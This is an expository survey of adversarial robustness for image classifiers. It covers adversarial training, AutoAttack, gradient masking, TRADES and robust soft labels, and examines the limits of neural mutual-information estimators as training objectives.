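# Mutual-Information Objectives and Robust Soft Labels for Adversarial Robustness, and Their Cost in Clean Accuracy

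## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the quantities used to compare models

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known since about 2013 that deep networks are vulnerable to such examples. This vulnerability matters most where a classifier has a security role, as in face recognition, malware detection and the vision systems of cars.

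Attacks can make a network without a suitable defence misclassify almost every image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained one network on photographs with random noise added. It correctly classified 94.64% of unaltered test photographs, but only 0.15% after an attack had adjusted them within a small limit. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Researchers claim to improve on it with two families of methods: one adds a mutual-information term to the training loss, and the other takes its training targets from a network that is already robust.

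### What the attacker may do

Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual one. For an image $x$ that a classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, the attacker may submit any valid image $z$ with $d(x,z) \le \epsilon$, and succeeds if the classifier assigns $z$ to any other class. Here $d$ is a chosen distance and $\epsilon$ is a chosen limit. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image.

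Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8. Some papers write this limit as 0.031, which is practically the same. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255. These figures are conventions. Papers use a cap on pixel changes because nobody has a workable definition of "looks the same to a person".

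The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, or has to craft examples on a different network and hope they transfer to the target. Robustness claims normally refer to the white-box setting.

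### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a loss $L$ small on average over images $x$ and labels $y$. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. Adversarial training looks instead for weights that make the loss small at the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

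$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training on what the attack produced.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one simple step:

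$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which brings back any value that has left the permitted range. For example, one colour value might be 120 in the original image, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, say 125, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. If the gradient is positive, a higher value would raise the loss, so the attack moves to 127, whatever the gradient's size. If the next gradient is also positive, the step would lead to 129, which is 9 away from the original, so the projection sets the value to 128. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the resulting image.

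Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 when training on CIFAR-10. In each round, they generated attacked images against the current network and updated its weights on those images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

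Their larger network reached 95.2% on unperturbed images with ordinary training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3% on unperturbed images and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). They called the 45.8% "still far from satisfactory". They also found that network size matters, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

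Models are compared on clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack within a stated limit. True robust accuracy would be the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, but an attack finds only some of the perturbations that cause errors. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

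Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached very similar losses, with no outliers. On this basis they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained by their own method. Croce and Hein later lowered the Mądry model's robust accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Other defences did much worse, and Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failures to two features of the standard version.

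One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, which the user has to choose and which strongly affects the result. Another is the cross-entropy loss. A network turns its raw class scores, the logits $z_i$, into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and the computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the classifier's decisions. One published CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and a robust accuracy of 79.67% under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but its robust accuracy was 40.22% under a better set of attacks.

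That set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four parts:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same scheme on a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits, so that rescaling them has no effect. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
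- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It makes up to 5,000 queries in a random search and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks use the same settings for every model, so the designers of a defence cannot, even by accident, choose settings that favour their model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Drops of that size are much larger than the improvements that most papers on new defences report, so an AutoAttack figure deserves more weight than a PGD figure. It is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Nothing has replaced it since. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*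 (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it alongside several single attacks and describes it as the evaluation that researchers trust most.

### Gradient masking

The vanishing gradient is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches in another way will find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not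 rely on masking.

They also list five signs of masking, each of them a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit it could replace the image entirely.
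- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

The signs may miss some cases, but they are easy to check. Readers cannot check the second sign if a paper reports only PGD results.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Both families of methods rest on a few quantities from information theory. With natural logarithms their unit is the nat. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

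$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. The cross-entropy is the entropy of $p$ plus that divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

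If $p$ puts all its probability on one class, its entropy is zero and the cross-entropy reduces to the training loss already described.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two and the distribution they would have if they were independent, which is the same as a drop in entropy:

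$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = H(A) - H(A\,|\,B)$$

For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum.

In CIFAR-10, the label $Y$ is equally likely to be any of ten classes, so its entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats. A representation $Z$ of the image is the output of some chosen layer of the network. If $Z$ always narrows the label down to two equally likely classes, the remaining uncertainty is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, and the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ is the difference, 1.609 nats. If $Z$ determines the label, $I(Z;Y)$ is 2.303 nats, which is the maximum because the remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero.

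The mutual information between the image and its representation, $I(X;Z)$, also includes whatever $Z$ retains about the background, lighting and pose, so the ceiling of 2.303 nats does not apply to it. In the limiting case, the representation copies its input and the mutual information equals the input's entropy, $I(X;X) = H(X)$, as Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) note in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*. Estimating any of these values for real images from a finite sample is hard.

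### TRADES

Most later comparisons use two baselines, Mądry's adversarial training and a method called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. They begin by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. One is the natural error, the share that the model gets wrong without any attack. The other is the boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across. TRADES has one term for each. In the form that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) use in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, with $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output probabilities, the loss is

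$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(x)) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big)$$

The first term is ordinary training on clean images. The second penalises any divergence between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images, without using the label. The attack in this term pushes the two outputs apart, whereas Mądry's attack pushes the output away from the correct class. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise before the attack's first step.

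The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.68% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. Other methods that improve robustness also often reduce clean accuracy.

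Models trained with TRADES can show gradient masking. Li and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings ($\beta = 3$, batches of 256 images) and different random seeds. A run without gradient masking reached 24.41% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while a run with it reached 28.72% and 10.42%. Square Attack, a black-box attack, was enough to reduce the second model's accuracy to 12.15%, well below its accuracy under the white-box PGD-10. Gradient masking appeared in seven of ten runs at this setting and in none of ten with $\beta = 6$. Choosing between the two models by PGD-10 accuracy would select the one with about half the AutoAttack accuracy. The finding is also relevant to robust soft labels, since those methods also train a network to match one set of output probabilities to another.

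### Soft labels, and two claims about robustness

A hard label puts all its probability on one class, while a soft label spreads it over the classes, say 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.01 for the rest. Soft labels usually come from distillation, in which a trained network, the teacher, outputs probabilities for each image, and a second network, the student, uses them as its training target. Many versions divide the teacher's logits by a temperature before the softmax. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2, so the higher temperature shifts probability towards the teacher's second and third choices. A robust soft label comes from an adversarially trained teacher, and a natural soft label from a teacher trained only on unperturbed images.

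Robust overfitting complicates every comparison between models. It is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training, while robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that a CIFAR-10 model's error under PGD-10 rose from 43.2% at its lowest to 51.4% at the end of training. Stopping at the lowest point was enough to bring Mądry's method level with TRADES, for which Zhang and colleagues had reported an error of 43.4%. A new method can therefore look better than an old one only because its training stopped at a better time.

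The first claim is that adding an information term to the training objective makes a network more robust, but versions of this claim seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues train a representation to keep $I(X;Z)$ high even when an adversary perturbs the input. Information bottleneck methods aim for high $I(Z;Y)$ and low $I(X;Z)$, on the grounds that a representation that discards irrelevant detail gives an attacker less to exploit. If one approach gains robustness by raising $I(X;Z)$ and the other by lowering it, $I(X;Z)$ may not be responsible for the gains in either case.

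The second claim is that a student becomes more robust when its targets are robust soft labels instead of hard ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats such labels as crucial and combines them with an information objective. It also gives baselines for both claims, using ResNet-18 at the 8/255 limit. Under AutoAttack, Mądry's adversarial training scored 47.73% on CIFAR-10 and 24.01% on CIFAR-100, while TRADES scored 49.58% and 25.27%. These figures come from the best checkpoint, which Kuang and colleagues chose by PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, so all four are probably slightly high. At the end of training, the CIFAR-10 figures were 41.58% for Mądry's method and 47.02% for TRADES. The choice of checkpoint therefore changed the accuracy of Mądry's method by about six points, more than three times the gap between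 it and TRADES at the best checkpoint.

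## What a mutual-information estimator measures

Calculating the mutual information between images and their representations requires the full probability distribution of both, which a finite set of images does not provide. The entropy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is at most 3,072 × ln 256, or about 17,000 nats. Real photographs have less, but nobody knows how much less.

If the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set all differ and the network gives each one its own representation, counting puts $I(X;Z)$ at ln 50,000 = 10.82 nats. This value depends only on the size of the training set, so counting cannot distinguish a robust network from an untrained one. Older estimators use the distances between neighbouring samples, but they often perform poorly on high-dimensional data, as *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) notes.

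Researchers therefore train a second network, the critic, which takes an image and a representation and returns a score $T$. Training raises the score of real pairs, where the representation was computed from that image, and lowers the score of shuffled pairs, where it was computed from a different one. The more information a representation contains about its image, the better a good critic can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones.

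### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and MINE

Let $P$ be the distribution of real pairs and $Q$ the distribution of shuffled pairs, in which image and representation are independent. The mutual information is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short derivation of a lower bound on it. For any third distribution $R$,

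$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{R}{Q}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{R}{Q}\Big],$$

because a KL divergence is never negative. Now let $R = Q\,e^{T}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}]$, which multiplies the probability of each pair by $e^T$ and rescales the result so that it sums to 1. Substituting this for $R$ gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[T(X,Z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T(X,Z)}\big]$$

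The bound holds for every bounded critic $T$. It equals the mutual information when $T$ is $\ln(P/Q)$ plus any constant, so the best critic scores each pair by how much more often it occurs than it would if the two variables were independent.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely images and $Z$ identifies which one the network received. The mutual information is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If a critic scores matching pairs $t$ and all others 0, the bound is $t - \ln(e^t/4 + 3/4)$, because a shuffled pair matches by chance a quarter of the time. This is 0 for $t=0$, 1.046 for $t=2$ and 1.366 for $t=5$. The bound rises because the critic improves, while the representation stays the same.

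Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built a training procedure on this bound and called it MINE. Each step has four parts:

1. Pass a batch of images through the network to obtain real pairs.
2. Shuffle the representations within the batch to obtain mismatched pairs.
3. Compute the bound with batch averages in place of the two expectations.
4. Adjust the critic's weights to raise the result.

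The estimate is differentiable, so its gradient can also train the network that produces $Z$ to raise or lower the estimate. The batch average inside the logarithm biases the gradient, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a running average over many batches.

Belghazi et al. proved that MINE converges to the true mutual information given enough samples and a suitable critic. They also claimed that the required number of samples grows only moderately, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in that proof. With the error corrected, the number grows exponentially with the largest score the critic may give, and the estimate can be large only if the critic gives large scores.

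On a finite batch, MINE does not give a true bound. The inequality holds for exact expectations, but MINE subtracts the logarithm of a batch average, which is too low on average, so the estimate is biased upward. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes MINE's estimates as neither upper nor lower bounds. In an extreme case, a critic could memorise a fixed sample of real pairs and score them 50 and everything else 0. If none of those pairs recurs among the shuffled ones, the estimate is 50 nats, whatever the true value.

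A related bound, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), avoids this problem. It is $\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T-1}]$, with no logarithm around the average, so fresh samples give an unbiased estimate of it. But for any critic, it is never tighter than the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

### InfoNCE and Deep InfoMax

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 as part of a method called contrastive predictive coding, replaces the real-or-shuffled comparison with a multiple-choice one. For each image in a batch of $K$, the critic scores all $K$ representations, only one of which belongs to that image:

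$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{T(x_i,z_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(x_i,z_j)}}\right]$$

Apart from the factor $K$, the fraction is the softmax probability that the critic assigns to the correct partner. Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that this expression is a lower bound on mutual information. The bound is in nats, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) states that it approaches the true mutual information as the batch grows.

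Deep InfoMax is a method for learning representations without labels, which Hjelm and colleagues introduced in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018). Its global version pairs the whole image with the representation. Its local version pairs the representation with features from separate patches of the image, which favours information that the patches share. Both versions can use an objective derived from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

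$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[-\ln(1+e^{-T})\big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln(1+e^{T})\big]$$

This is the negative of the usual loss for a classifier that separates real pairs from shuffled ones, and it does not estimate mutual information in nats. A critic that scores every pair 0 gets a value of −1.386, and no critic can exceed 0. In the example with four images, the best critic reaches −0.63. With a thousand images it reaches −0.01, although the mutual information has risen from 1.39 to 6.91 nats. Increasing the number of images to a million would add less than 0.01 to the objective.

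The Jensen–Shannon objective still works as a training signal. *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation* (2019) uses it because it is stable and the method only has to maximise the information, not know its precise value. Poole and colleagues obtain an estimate in nats by training the critic with this objective and then inserting its scores, plus 1, into the NWJ bound. A paper that reports only the Jensen–Shannon objective has not measured how many nats its method added.

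Raising a valid lower bound on mutual information guarantees a larger minimum, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the information falls. The estimate can also fall because the network changes its representation in a way the critic handles badly. Information bottleneck methods face this problem because they aim to reduce $I(X;Z)$. Poole and colleagues therefore recommend upper bounds for reducing dependence between variables.

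### Limits on large values

The InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$, where $K$ is the batch size, because a softmax probability cannot exceed 1. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives this ceiling, which is 6.93 nats for a batch of 1,024. At that batch size, a critic that always assigns the correct partner a probability of 0.5 produces an estimate of 6.24 nats, and one that assigns it 0.99 produces 6.92. Neither estimate can distinguish a true mutual information of 10 nats from one of 1,000. The ceiling is not a problem for the physical systems in that paper, where the information is at most a few bits, but images and their representations may share far more. Raising the ceiling by one nat requires a batch about 2.7 times as large, and the number of scores grows with the square of the batch size.

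McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, lies below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. For $N \ge 50$, the number returned is at most $2\ln N + 5$ at least 96% of the time. With 50,000 images, this limit is 26.6 nats.

The proof uses the birthday problem. Suppose photographs came from a fixed pool of 125 billion, all equally likely. A sample of 50,000 would contain a duplicate about 1% of the time, so it would usually look like a sample from an unlimited pool. The fixed pool's entropy is 25.6 nats, and its mutual information with any representation cannot be higher. A procedure that has to be correct for the fixed pool therefore cannot return much more than this for the unlimited one. An estimator can still return a larger number, but that number has no guarantee without assumptions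 about the distribution.

McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which the exact answer is known. Each estimator received 128 samples per step for 3,000 steps, with settings tuned to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value. The results in nats were:

| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
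| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

MINE and InfoNCE missed about a third of the information even in the first row, where the true value was below InfoNCE's ceiling of 4.85. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which fits one probability model to $X$ and another to $X$ given $Y$, the second variable in the pair, then subtracts the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. The result may be above or below the true value. The method did well here partly because Gaussian variables are easy to model. For photographs, a small relative error in either entropy could be larger than the information itself.

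The low values of MINE and NWJ also hide how much these estimators fluctuate. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from $n$ shuffled pairs is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(X;Z)} - 1}{n}$$

The same expression holds for MINE when $n$ is large. With a batch of 1,024, the standard deviation is at least 0.09 nats when the mutual information is 2.3 nats, and at least 4.6 nats when it is 10. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat would take a batch of about 22,000 at 10 nats of mutual information and about 485 million at 20. It is this large because MINE averages $e^T$ over shuffled pairs, and that average depends on rare pairs with very high scores, which most batches don't contain.

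Song and Ermon reduced the variance by clipping these scores, which can introduce bias. Their estimator, SMILE, had nearly a hundred times less variance than NWJ in some of their Gaussian tests, with similar bias. Poole and colleagues instead built a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE that trade off bias against variance. None of the estimators they tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

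Their experiments also tested the accuracy of the bounds' gradients, which matter more for training than the estimated value. For a simple encoder with a known true gradient, InfoNCE-like bounds gave more accurate gradients at small batch sizes and low information, and NWJ-like bounds did so at large batch sizes and high information. A training method would therefore need to switch bounds as the information in its representation changed.

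### Tests on real images

Nobody knows the true mutual information for photographs, but any correct estimator has to satisfy certain rules. Song and Ermon tested three of these on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using as the second variable the same image with its lower rows masked:

- Independence: unrelated variables have zero mutual information.
- Data processing: adding a further-masked copy of an image that is already present adds no information.
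- Additivity: two independent images paired with their two masked versions have twice the information of one such pair.

No estimator passed all three tests. MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE failed the additivity test except when very few rows were visible. With many rows visible, their estimates for two images were about the same as for one. A method based on generative models passed the additivity test almost perfectly but failed the independence test. On the data-processing test, it did badly on CIFAR-10, and MINE failed on MNIST.

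The additivity failure is serious for training methods because an estimator that gives the same value for one image and for two cannot rank representations correctly. A constant error would be tolerable, since it would leave the ranking unchanged. Song and Ermon conclude that the practical successes of these estimators "might have little connections to optimizing mutual information".

### Infinite information in deterministic networks

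Critics can underestimate $I(X;Z)$, but for most classifiers the quantity itself is also a problem, because it can be infinite. Suppose that $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that $Z$ is an exact copy. If we divide the range into 10 equal bins and record only which bin each value falls in, the mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. It rises to 6.9 nats with a thousand bins and 13.8 with a million. McAllester and Stratos show that the mutual information of continuous variables is the least upper bound over all such divisions, so in this example it is infinite.

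The same argument applies to a network without random noise whose output varies continuously with a continuous input. All real pairs satisfy $z = f(x)$, but a shuffled pair satisfies it with probability zero. Belghazi and colleagues note that the KL divergence is infinite in such a case. The exceptions are networks that discard almost everything about the input, for instance because their output can take only finitely many values.

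Stored photographs have whole-number pixel values, so the mutual information is finite, but it is still useless for comparing most networks. Any network that gives different images different representations has $I(X;Z) = H(X)$, regardless of how well it classifies or how robust it is. For such a network, the plain Deep InfoMax objective, which *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024) writes as maximising $I(X; f(X))$, is already at its maximum before training.

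A finite estimate that changes during training must therefore reflect something else, such as the width of the bins, the batch size or the patterns the critic can detect. Poole and colleagues cite work by Saxe and colleagues (2018) in which the estimator's settings affected the conclusions. The same difficulty arises for Zhu and colleagues' aim of keeping the information high under the worst perturbation. If the true value is infinite for both clean and perturbed images, the difference between the two values is undefined.

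### Information about the label

$I(Z;Y)$ has none of these problems of scale, because the label's entropy caps it. Even the cap for CIFAR-100, 4.605 nats, lies below the InfoNCE ceiling for a batch of 128. A simpler bound is also available. Poole and colleagues describe a general one by Barber and Agakov. For labels and a classifier that outputs probabilities $q(y\,|\,z)$, it becomes

$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(Y\,|\,Z)\big]$$

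The last term is the negative of the classifier's cross-entropy. A CIFAR-10 model with a cross-entropy of 0.5 nats on test images has an $I(Z;Y)$ of at least about 1.80 nats. Because the label entropy is fixed, ordinary training already maximises this bound. Adding another term of this form only increases the weight on the cross-entropy.

$I(Z;Y)$ can be high even when a classifier cannot use the information. If each photograph has only one correct label, the raw pixels already determine it, and $I(X;Y)$ is at its maximum. Later layers can only preserve or lose this information, but they can make it easier to extract. A person can still identify the object in an adversarially perturbed photograph, so the label information is still in the pixels even when the network misclassifies the photograph. Confident errors can make the bound above negative by raising the cross-entropy beyond 2.303 nats.

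### Is the information responsible for good representations?

Song and Ermon cite *On mutual information maximization for representation learning* (Tschannen et al., 2019), a study of unsupervised learning, as evidence that higher estimated mutual information does not seem to improve predictions in later classification tasks. If the estimate does not explain why some representations are better, the design of the critic and the network plausibly does.

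A joint critic processes the image and the representation together, while a separable critic passes each through its own network and multiplies the outputs. The separable design needs far fewer network passes for a large batch. In Poole and colleagues' experiments, separable critics generally gave worse estimates than joint critics with NWJ and Jensen–Shannon training, while InfoNCE depended less on the choice of critic. A separable critic can also influence the representation directly, because it rewards only features that two separate networks can match by multiplication.

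An additional penalty can have a similar effect. Poole and colleagues trained a representation of simple white shapes by maximising information, but noted earlier evidence that this alone does not produce useful representations from finite data. They therefore added a penalty on the KL divergence between the representation's distributions for an image with and without random noise. The resulting representation captured position and size but not rotation. The penalty has nearly the same form as the second term of TRADES, with random noise in place of an attack. If a robust training method added both an information term and a penalty like this, the penalty alone might explain much of the gain.

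### Estimators and benchmarks since 2025

Newer work has improved estimation mainly by stating its assumptions about the data. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), a neural estimator works only if a few underlying factors account for the dependence, the critic is flexible enough to represent them, and there are enough samples. The paper provides a rule for stopping the critic's training early, a test for bias that repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, and confidence intervals, which are rare in this field. It also introduces critics with less bias and variance when mutual information is high. These results are consistent with McAllester and Stratos's theorem, which covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution.

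Other new estimators learn a gradual transformation between distributions instead of a critic. *FMMI* (2025) trains a network to move samples from the shuffled distribution to the real one. The mutual information is the entropy lost in this move, which the method calculates from how much the movement spreads points out or draws them together. A second version transforms only one of the two variables, which can be more efficient in high dimensions. Both versions converge to the true value under stated assumptions.

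These methods require more computation. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* identifies cases that are unusually difficult for each class of estimator, and disputes the suggestion from earlier benchmarks that more computation always gives a better estimate. Choosing the most computationally intensive estimator therefore does not guarantee the best estimate. A better estimator also cannot make an infinite $I(X;Z)$ finite.

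### Controls for claims about robustness

Higher robust accuracy after adding an information term shows that the term helped, but it does not show that information was the reason. Three controls would help to separate the possible causes:

- **A different critic.** Researchers can repeat the training with another estimator of the same quantity, for example InfoNCE in place of Jensen–Shannon or a joint critic in place of a separable one. If the gain disappears, it probably came from the original critic. They should also freeze each finished model and train a new critic on its representations, then compare the estimates on images that neither network has used. This would reveal whether the information moved in the intended direction or the model had merely adapted to its own critic.

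- **A penalty of equal strength that involves no information estimate.** Suitable choices include a limit on the size of the representation or a penalty on how much the output changes under random noise. Researchers can set its weight so that its gradients are on average as large as those of the information term. Both models then need the same stopping rule and the same AutoAttack test. If they are equally robust, the information term has no special role.

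- **Noise that makes the information finite.** Adding random noise of a fixed size to the representation gives $I(X;Z)$ a finite value that training can change. The noise level has to be part of the result, because halving the noise adds up to ln 2 = 0.69 nats for each independent dimension. When the noise distribution is known, Poole and colleagues can bound the information from both sides without a critic, though small batches leave a wide gap between the bounds. A further model needs the same noise but no information term, because noise alone can change accuracy. If the noise stays on during testing, the attack has to average its gradients over many noise samples, or the noise may cause gradient masking.

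Belghazi and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on MNIST, but they measured only clean error. An earlier bottleneck method had an error of 1.13%, or 1.06% with noise added to the input. MINE with input noise reached 1.01%. More than half of the total improvement therefore came before MINE replaced the original estimator, and the rest amounts to about five of the 10,000 test images.

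## Maximising the information that survives the worst perturbation

Zhu and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a representation, separate from any classifier that uses it. They split a network into an encoder $g$, which turns an image into a representation, and a classifier $h$, which turns the representation into a label. If researchers can make the encoder robust on its own, they can train it once on unlabelled images and reuse it for many tasks.

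Zhu and colleagues start from the principle behind Deep InfoMax, which chooses the encoder $g$ that maximises $I(X;g(X))$. This principle alone gives almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, a classifier on top of such an encoder had a clean accuracy of 58.77% and a robust accuracy of 0.22% under PGD. They therefore ask how much of the information an attacker can remove.

### Representation vulnerability

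Let $X'$ stand for the images after an attacker has moved each of them by at most $\epsilon$. The representation vulnerability of an encoder is the largest drop in mutual information that such an attacker can cause:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \max_{X'} \big[\, I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X')) \,\big]$$

The worst-case mutual information, $\min_{X'} I(X';g(X'))$, is the information that remains after the most damaging shift. For example, if the encoder gives each of four equally likely images a different output, the information is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If the attacker can move the images so that two share one output and the other two share another, 0.693 nats remain, and the vulnerability is also 0.693 nats. The attack works on the whole set of images at once because the information an output gives about its image depends on which other images share that output.

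The vulnerability is never negative, since the attacker may leave every image alone. It requires no labels and works with any distance between images. It also stays the same if we multiply all the encoder's outputs by a constant, so an encoder can't reduce it just by shrinking its outputs, as it could if vulnerability were defined by how far the outputs move.

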